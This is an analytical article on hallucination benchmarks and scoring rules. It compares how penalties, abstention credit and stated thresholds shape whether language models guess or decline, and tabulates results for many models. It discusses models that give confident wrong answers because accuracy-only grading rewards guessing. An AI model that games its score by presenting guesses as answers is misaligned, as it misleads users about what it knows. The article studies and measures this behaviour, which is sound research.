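A model that refuses every question gives no correct or incorrect answers, so its index is 0. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right also scores 0, though few users would find the two models equally useful.

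The wrong share of failures, which Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate, uses the same letters:

i/(p + i + a).

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, 50 partially correctly and 300 wrongly, and refuses 250. Its index is 10, and wrong answers make up 50% of its failures. If it guessed on the 250 questions it refused and got 100 right and 150 wrong, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 50%, but its index would fall to 5 and wrong answers would make up 90% of its failures.

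The share of failures that are wrong answers makes sense only alongside accuracy. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect 0%, so a developer who tried only to minimise this share would end up with a model that never answers. Even a correct answer can make the share worse. If a model gives 20 wrong answers and 80 refusals, the share is 20%. If it then answers one of those 80 questions correctly, the number of failures falls to 99 and the share rises to 20.2%.

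### What a list of two years earns

The score for "1896 or 1897" depends on both the penalty and how the grader treats lists. A lenient grader, such as a program that searches the response for the gold answer, accepts any list containing that answer. Graders using the original SimpleQA prompt mark a list that doesn't commit to one answer as incorrect, while those using the SimpleQA Verified prompt mark it as not attempted. The table gives the expected points for each response.

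| Scoring | Commit to 1896 | Refuse | "1896 or 1897" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, either SimpleQA prompt | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1, original SimpleQA prompt | −0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| Penalty of 1, SimpleQA Verified prompt | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient match, no penalty | 0.45 | 0 | 0.85 |

Under the lenient match, listing two years scores almost twice as much as committing to one. Naming all three would earn a full point, so the model's best strategy is to name every candidate it can think of. A penalty of 1 barely discourages this, because the two-year list would still earn 0.70.

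The original SimpleQA prompt removes the gain from listing several answers only if the grader applies it consistently. With no penalty, listing would score higher than committing to one answer if the grader mistakenly accepted more than 53% of the lists that contain the gold answer, since 0.53 times 0.85 is about 0.45. Under the revised rule and the F-score that Haas and colleagues use, an uncommitted list leaves C and A unchanged, so it gains nothing over a refusal.

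But the list gives the user a place to start looking, which a refusal does not. Someone using it to search birth registers year by year would have an 85% chance of finding Racim in the first two volumes. The benchmark records the same result for both responses, so training a model to maximise its score does not favour the more helpful one.

A model can still pass the information on by saying "1896 or 1897, more likely 1896", which the revised rule treats as a commitment to 1896. Under plain accuracy or the F-score, this earns the same as a bare "1896", so the model can mention the second year without losing points. Under a penalty of 1, however, adding "more likely 1896" lowers the expected score of the list from 0 to −0.10, which discourages the model from saying which year is likelier even though the user would benefit from knowing.

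### Credit for sets of answers

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) adapts six scoring schemes from education to multiple-choice tests of language models. Several of these schemes reward partial knowledge by giving a model credit for narrowing the options.

In elimination scoring, which dates from the 1950s, test-takers cross out the options they think are wrong. Their score is the proportion of wrong options crossed out, or 0 if they cross out the right one. A stricter version gives 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong option crossed out, where n is the number of options, and deducts a full point for crossing out the right one. If the Racim question offered only the three years, the expected scores would be as follows.

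| Rule | Keep only 1896 | Keep 1896 and 1897 | Keep all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination scoring | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Elimination with a deduction | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0 |

The stricter rule rewards crossing out an option only when its probability is below 1/n. Here the limit is one third, so the best response leaves out 1898 and lists the other two years.

Ordinary negative marking, another of the six schemes, deducts 1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer to a question with n options, so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. By the earlier formula, the threshold for answering is 1/n. With three options the model should still answer 1896, because 0.45 is above one third. This deduction is much milder than a penalty of 1 and discourages only guesses that are no better than chance.

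Other schemes score an answer according to the confidence stated with it. In confidence-based marking, a low-confidence answer earns 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, a medium-confidence answer earns 2 or −2, and a high-confidence answer earns 3 or −6. Medium confidence gives the best expected score when the probability of being right is between two thirds and 0.8, and high confidence does above 0.8. The answer 1896, which has a 0.45 probability of being right, is best given with low confidence, for an expected score of 0.45 points, compared with −1.95 at high confidence. Refusing never improves the expected score, because a wrong low-confidence answer carries no penalty.

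A model can also assign a probability to every option. The Brier score then adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. If a model believes the probability is 0.45 for 1896, 0.40 for 1897 and 0.15 for a third option, reporting those numbers gives an expected score of 0.615. Splitting the probability evenly between 1896 and 1897 gives 0.65, and claiming certainty about 1896 gives 1.10. Honest reporting gives the best expected score, and it also shows that the model considers 1896 slightly more likely than 1897.

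Another scheme lets the model keep answering until it is right, but awards fewer points with each attempt. Trying 1896 first and 1897 second would earn an expected 0.65 points, compared with 0.625 in the opposite order. *Check The Scoreboard* ranked 31 models by each scheme. The rankings based on elimination, stated probabilities and repeated attempts differed most from the ranking by accuracy.

These schemes rely on a fixed set of options, which closed-book questions such as those in SimpleQA do not have. A simple adaptation would divide the point among the candidates, so that a list of two containing the right year earned half a point, and deduct a point for a list that missed it. The two-year list would earn an expected 0.275, more than giving one year or refusing. But listing all three years would earn more still, a third of a point, and a model that could identify only the century could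 list all hundred years and score higher than if it refused, so the rule would also need a penalty for long lists.

### Why models make false statements in the first place

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that wrong answers persist because models have an incentive to guess. They revised the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both versions begin with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.

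Some researchers argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if all the training text were true. A model that has read many biographies learns to put a date after "was born on". It does this even for a person whose birthday it has never seen, though it can't have learned the correct date from the text.

The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a collection in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from all plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort them if one accepts every statement whose probability under the model exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that

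error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off and the share of training text that does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

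If the two corrections are negligible, a model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will therefore write false ones at least 20% of the time. Sorting is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but not for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

For facts without a pattern, the researchers derive a minimum error rate that is roughly the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training text. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ and some smaller corrections from this minimum. For birthdays with a billion training examples, the smaller corrections total about one percentage point.

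This minimum does not account for every kind of error. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these are usually mentioned many times and few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. They attribute counting errors to a similar weakness. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one.

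The theorem also doesn't imply that errors are inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors. It would have a large δ and so be badly calibrated by this measure. But the measure concerns the probabilities of whole texts, and a model could score badly on it while still telling users accurately how confident it is.

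### Why guessing survives later training

Later training can teach a model to refuse, and Kalai and colleagues accept that several methods have reduced false statements. They argue that models still guess because developers choose data, methods and finished models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for a refusal. Under this binary grading, a wrong answer carries no penalty and some answer always has a chance of earning the point, so refusing is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

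The researchers examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in 2025 to see how common binary grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, rates responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a refusal may still score below a false answer.

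The 2026 paper tests how scoring affects a developer's choices. The researchers had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model kept the first one, and otherwise it refused. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But when each wrong answer lost one point, Gemini 3 Pro's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

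The experiment is good evidence that scoring by accuracy can penalize a useful safeguard. It does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers' pursuit of higher accuracy scores. Measuring that would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another pressure to guess. Many developers train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to uncertain ones, a preference that changing the benchmarks would not remove.

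### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in benchmark questions. In the 2025 version of their paper, each question ends with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, along with the scoring: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty comes from rearranging the earlier threshold formula. The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, and the 2026 version uses 3.

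The 2026 paper calls such questions "open rubric" and mostly uses an equivalent rule without negative scores. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns the threshold t, and a wrong answer earns nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, answering 1896 would earn an expected 0.45 points and refusing would earn 0.5, so refusing is still better. The researchers find this version easier to understand. If a refusal earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

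India's JEE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers and printed the rules in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks for language models to state their penalties too, because the right penalty depends on the situation. For example, a false capacity limit for a lift is more dangerous than a wrongly expanded acronym. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty, a model that often abstains may score lower than one that often guesses only because its developer assumed a different penalty.

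The AA-Omniscience instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident and say that refusing is better than being wrong, but they do not give the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that is 45% sure of 1896 therefore has no indication that the threshold for answering is 50%.

Whatever the stated confidence threshold, the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds it and refuse otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it by changing the threshold and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

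They also want these instructions added to established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because developers give little attention to specialised tests of false statements. In the 2026 experiment, though, the penalty of 1 favoured the safeguard even when the questions did not mention the penalty. Announcing the rules matters more when a test scores accuracy alone, because a model told that wrong answers carry no penalty can guess freely on that test and still be cautious elsewhere.

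### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not remove the need to refuse, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. When a search finds nothing, binary grading still rewards a guess. They also argue that recognising limits does not require a large model and may be easier for a small one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

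New scoring is still needed even though some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, already publish a calibration error. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration error of zero, but a user who ignored the warnings would receive only false answers.

Not everyone agrees on what a hallucination is, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, on which the later work builds, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Kalai and colleagues reply that their newer bound holds for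 any set of statements one chooses to call errors, provided the training text contains none of them. This answers the mathematical objection, but anyone applying the result still has to decide what counts as an error.

The researchers concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could adjust perfectly to announced penalties and still misjudge how cautious to be when a user simply asks about the load limit of a lift. Tests could measure that judgement by applying penalties that suit each situation without announcing them, but someone would first have to quantify each kind of harm.

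They also call their division into correct answers, errors and refusals a "false trichotomy", because it ignores how bad an error is and how a model expresses uncertainty. An announced penalty of 1 would discourage the model in the Racim example from asserting 1896, but it would not reward the model for telling the user that the year was probably 1896 or 1897.

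## How large models compare on benchmark questions

Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study in *Nature* compared three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built and released openly. Each family included raw models, trained only to predict text, and models trained further to follow instructions. The researchers asked every model the same questions in several wordings and classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

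The larger and further-trained models got more questions right and avoided far fewer. On the questions they still failed, wrong answers largely replaced avoidance. Some of the lost avoidance was irrelevant text rather than caution, because raw models often continue a question with such text and the scheme counts it as avoidant. But the models did not learn to avoid the questions they were likely to get wrong. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely grew faster than errors did, and the people who checked outputs for the study often mistook the errors for right answers.

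In later results, larger models still tend to guess more when they don't know the answer, but newer models don't always guess more than older ones.

### The first SimpleQA results

Wei and colleagues tested eight models when they released SimpleQA in 2024. The last column of the table below, calculated from their figures, is the share of failures that were wrong answers. All numbers in the table are percentages.

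| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 69 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 84 |

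The three Claude 3 models behave much as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted. Opus, the largest, attempted far more questions than Haiku, the smallest, and the extra answers were split almost evenly between right and wrong.

Size has a different effect in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both attempted nearly every question, so the larger model's extra knowledge reduced its wrong answers. The larger o1-preview also gave fewer wrong answers than o1-mini, but its refusals fell by a larger proportion, so wrong answers made up more of its failures. A larger model can therefore make fewer errors and still be more prone to guess instead of refusing.

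Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar F-scores, 35.0 and 38.4. If each wrong answer lost a point, they would score −7.2 and −22.6. All eight models would score below zero, with o1-preview the highest at −5.4.

### Rescoring the models of 2025

Haas and colleagues published accuracy and the share of questions attempted for 13 models on SimpleQA Verified. Subtracting accuracy from the share attempted gives the share of questions answered wrong. The final column shows each model's score per 100 questions after deducting one point for each wrong answer.

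| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong share of failures | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 98 | 11.7 |
| GPT 5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 89 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 99 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 20 | 2.9 |
| GPT 5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 28 | −5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 24 | −8.9 |
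| GPT 4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 99 | −19.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 36 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 95 | −28.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 | 95 | −31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 96 | −41.3 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 95 | −50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 | 82 | −63.6 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on accuracy (34.4% to 19.2%) and F-score (34.9 to 28.3). With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 leads by 31 points, and even GPT 5 Nano, which answered only 102 of 1,000 questions correctly, overtakes GPT-4o. Any penalty above about a third of a point puts Claude Opus 4 ahead of GPT-4o.

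o4-mini and GPT 5 Mini are both small OpenAI models from 2025. o4-mini got 57 more questions right than GPT 5 Mini and 504 more wrong. Accuracy favours o4-mini, but a deduction of only an eighth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order.

GPT 5 Mini's refusals also seem to have fallen disproportionately on questions it would have got wrong. o4-mini was right on 23.8% of its attempts. If GPT 5 Mini would have been about as accurate across all the questions and had refused at random, about 96 of its 404 answers would have been right, but 173 were.

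The larger pair, o3 and GPT 5, differ much less. GPT 5 declined 47 more questions than o3 and gave 40 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. A difference of 7 in 1,000 questions is well within chance variation, so the extra refusals had almost no effect on how many questions GPT 5 answered correctly. The extra refusals were also rare, and GPT 5 still gave 437 wrong answers.

A model that knows enough can rank first even if it rarely declines to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never declined, yet it leads by accuracy, by F-score and by the score with a penalty of 1. Claude Opus 4 overtakes it only when the penalty exceeds about 1.3. At that level, every model in the table has a negative score and would do better by refusing all 1,000 questions.

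The choice of questions puts GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4's was 4.0 points lower, possibly because it shares weaknesses with its predecessor. Since the two scores fell by similar amounts, the selection can't explain the gap between the models.

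### AA-Omniscience at its launch

The SimpleQA questions resemble trivia. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, instead covers professional subjects in six fields that account for 44% of US wages. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues filtered them by testing them on models from several companies.

Most models guessed despite instructions to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, both at 39%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% and Grok 4 to 64%, or about 49 and 39 of every 100 questions overall. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate (36%) but answered about 31 of every 100 questions wrongly, so it had the best score,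 4.8.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered 16% of the questions correctly, but wrong answers made up only 26% of its failures. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit systems with a search engine, because it can pass on the questions it doesn't know.

A model's general ability predicted this behaviour poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an older model, scored above Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which outperform it on most other tasks. The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences.

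Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead within days. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model scored 13, mainly because of its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. By then, four of 40 models had scores above zero.

### Size

By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had results for well over a hundred models, including models of several sizes from the same family. The table below shows Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The score is the Omniscience Index, and the other figures are percentages.

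| Parameters | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong share of failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1 | 36 | 63 | 37 | −35 |
| 4 billion | 13 | 70 | 18 | 80 | −57 |
| 9 billion | 15 | 70 | 15 | 82 | −56 |
| 27 billion | 21 | 63 | 16 | 80 | −42 |
| 122 billion | 25 | 64 | 11 | 85 | −40 |
| 397 billion | 31 | 61 | 8 | 89 | −30 |

Accuracy rises with each increase in model size, and so does the share of failures that are wrong answers, apart from one small dip. From 4 billion parameters upwards, the gain in right answers comes mostly from fewer refusals, and the proportion of wrong answers falls only slowly. The smallest model got only 65 of 6,000 questions right, but its score is the second best in the family because it usually didn't answer.

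In mid-2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, topped the list with an even smaller share. Artificial Analysis reported that wrong answers made up just 1% of its failures, but this share does not measure how much a model knows.

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models follow the same pattern as Alibaba's. With reasoning switched on, wrong answers made up 26% of Haiku's failures, 47% of Sonnet's and 60% of Opus's, while accuracy was 17%, 32% and 46% respectively. One exception is Google's small open Gemma 3 models, among which the 27-billion-parameter version guessed less than the 4-billion one (90% against 99%).

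A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a larger model knows something relevant about more questions, so it more often finds an answer that looks right. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with their Māori example. But developers also train their large and small models differently, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

### Developer and date

Successive models from one company can differ from each other more than large models differ from small ones. These percentages are from the same March 2026 results, with each model at the highest reasoning setting listed for it.

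| Developer | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 22 | 56 | 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 36 | 47 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 28 | 32 | 46 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 41 | 49 | 11 | 82 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 38 | 32 | 30 | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 44 | 45 | 11 | 80 |
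| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 53 | 8 | 87 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50 |

OpenAI's models became more cautious and then less so. Anthropic's Sonnet models guessed more as they improved, until Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The clearest change is between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Out of 6,000 questions, the newer model answered 39 fewer correctly and 1,067 fewer incorrectly. Its knowledge had hardly changed, so Google must have altered how the model behaves when it is unsure.

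This is the strongest evidence against treating Zhou and colleagues' result as a rule that holds for each new generation of models. A company can greatly reduce wrong answers from one version to the next with little loss of accuracy, but wrong answers can also increase again in a later version.

Some of the differences between models come from settings. Many current models can reason at length before replying, and users can choose how much. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 gave 2,264 right answers and 2,263 wrong ones. At its highest setting it gave 364 more right answers and 425 more wrong ones, so the extra reasoning mostly replaced refusals with attempts that were right slightly less than half the time. With GPT-5.1, more reasoning reduced wrong answers, from 3,841 with reasoning switched off to 1,922 at high effort, while right answers rose from 1,744 to 2,255. Whether GPT-5.1 guesses less than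 GPT-5.2 therefore depends on the settings being compared.

In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest share of wrong answers among its failures, 17%.

### The most recent models

Models with nearly the same benchmark score can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which reached selected users in September 2026, a score of 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 43. Astra was right on 63% of the questions and Argon on 50%. But wrong answers made up 51% of Astra's failures and only 15% of Argon's, so out of 100 questions Astra gave about 19 wrong answers and Argon about 7 or 8.

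In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that another Google model, also limited to selected users, had taken the lead with a score of 54. The table combines that announcement with the rankings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others and may be off by one or two points, and by up to four for Claude Fable 5.1's share of failures.

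| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong share of failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | about 69 | 46 |

Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same score, but Fable 5.1 answers 20 more questions in every 100 correctly and about 20 more wrongly. A user who can check answers quickly would probably prefer Fable 5.1. Argon would be much safer for someone who has to act on the answer unchecked, though they would have to look elsewhere for an answer half the time.

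Carbon is less cautious than Argon. Per 100 questions, it gives ten more right answers and two or three more wrong ones, so Argon would score higher only if the scoring deducted roughly four times as many points for a wrong answer as it gave for a right one.

The ranking at the top depends on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a later version of the benchmark might deduct only half a point. Under that rule, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would both score about 57 and Carbon about 56, too close to rank given the rounding. Argon would drop to 47.

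These rankings predate Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first for general ability, with a score of 65 on the company's Intelligence Index. Judging by the earlier models, this score is a poor guide to how it responds to questions it can't answer correctly.

### Checking a reported rate

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Carbon on the same version of the benchmark, much lower than the 11% in the table. The lower figure cannot be right, because Carbon's published score is 54, and it would be about 56 if Carbon were right on 58% of the questions and wrong on 4.2% of the rest. The 4.2% is probably Argon's rate, which Artificial Analysis rounds to 4%.

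The headline can also be misread, because its rate is a share of failures, not of all questions. Although GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 51%, about three quarters of the answers it committed to on the September questions were right.

The same arithmetic shows that the March 2026 results were wrong to list a rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that never gives a wrong answer has a score equal to its accuracy, but at launch Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a score of 4.8, which puts its rate at about 49%. The zero probably stands for missing data.

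### How far the comparisons can be trusted

None of these benchmarks has a separate count of multiple-answer responses, such as "it was either 1896 or 1897", so the tables above don't show which model gives them most often. Claude Opus 4's 645 "not attempted" responses on SimpleQA Verified could include any number of them, as well as policy refusals.

The questions are also unusually hard, and the way they were chosen affects the split between wrong answers and refusals as well as the accuracy. Wei and colleagues' question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was incorrect, so a question with four refusals did not qualify. The set therefore favours questions that GPT-4 models answer incorrectly, which probably makes OpenAI's models of that period look more prone to giving wrong answers instead of declining,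 compared with Claude, than they would on a neutral sample. FACTS Parametric, which draws on what many users want to know, avoids some of this problem.

Memorised questions are less of a concern for AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis has released some of the benchmark's questions and kept the rest private, and it found that scores on the two sets differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

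A model's behaviour on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The next table compares the share of failures that were wrong answers for models that took both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Haas and colleagues used each model's standard settings, and the releases and reasoning settings may not match exactly across the two benchmarks.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience, March 2026 |
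|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 59% (August 2024 release), 38% (November 2024 release) |
| GPT 4.1 | 99% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 80% (high effort) |
| GPT 5 Mini | 28% | 42% (medium effort), 54% (high effort) |
| GPT 5 Nano | 36% | 49% (medium effort), 56% (high effort) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 41% (no reasoning), 29% (with reasoning) |

On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o guesses much more often than GPT 5 Mini. On AA-Omniscience the gap nearly closes, and the later release of GPT-4o guesses less than GPT 5 Mini. AA-Omniscience instructs models to admit ignorance, which may well have restrained those that otherwise answer everything, but this doesn't explain why GPT 5 Mini, GPT 5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4 guessed more than they did on SimpleQA Verified. The table shows that guessing rates don't carry over from one benchmark to the other, but it can't show why, because the benchmarks also differ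 in their subjects and grading rules.

Even on a single benchmark, changing the questions can change the result. Argon's wrong share of failures fell from 15% to 4% between the September set and version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis says that it removed questions that too many models could answer, and that most models score lower as a result. Argon's score, however, went up. If version 1.1 differs from the old set only by dropping questions, and Argon answered the remaining ones as before, the dropped questions must have included about three quarters of those it got wrong. It would be odd for a cautious model's mistakes to be concentrated in easy questions, so something else may have changed, such as the gold answers or the model itself.

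Another weakness of the wrong share of failures is that every model fails a different set of questions. On a test with 50 familiar questions and 50 obscure ones, one model might get all the familiar ones right, decline 40 of the obscure ones and answer the other 10 wrongly. Wrong answers would make up 20% of its failures. A second model might do the same on the obscure questions but also answer 30 of the familiar ones wrongly. Wrong answers would make up 50% of its 80 failures, although the two models are equally cautious about obscure facts.

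A fairer test would compare two models only on the questions that both fail. This requires the grade for each question, not just overall percentages. Artificial Analysis released 600 of its original 6,000 questions, so anyone can run two models on them and make the comparison. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that this sample is too small for reliable results on individual subjects.

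## What repeated questioning shows about wrong answers and lists of candidates

Most of the benchmark results above come from one graded response per question, so they don't show what a model would have answered on another try. A model can name several candidates in one response, as in "either June 24, 1896 or July 4, 1897", or it can give a single date each time it is asked, but not always the same one. A list is visible in a single response, but detecting answers that change requires repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times.

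Suppose three invented models each state Mohammed Racim's date of birth 30 times.

| Model | June 24, 1896 (correct) | March 12, 1898 | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 27, all different |

If a benchmark asks each of the three models once, and each happens to reply with March 12, 1898, it records three identical wrong answers. Model A consistently gives that date, so asking again won't expose the error. Model B usually gives the right date, so a user who asked several times and kept the most frequent answer would get the right one. Model C has almost no preference among dates and ought to have refused. Asking once can also overstate what a model knows, since once in 30 tries Model C gives the right date and gets full credit.

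Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the effect of luck on the score but doesn't distinguish these cases. A model that has a 50% chance of being right on every question scores about 50%, and so does a model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest.

### Thirty answers to every question

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* sorts errors by the answers a model gives when asked the same question many times. The researchers tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions. They asked each model every question from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, 30 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. They chose 30 because more tries rarely produced a right answer that had not already appeared.

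| Category | What the 30 answers must show |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | The model declines at least 15 times |
| Consistently correct | The right answer appears at least 15 times |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least 15 times |
| Two competing | The right answer and a wrong one each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by no more than 5 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers appear |

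The instruction-trained Mistral gave examples of each. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 names, and the right one, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once. When asked which letter appears in no American state's name, it gave the right answer, Q, 15 times and X 15 times.

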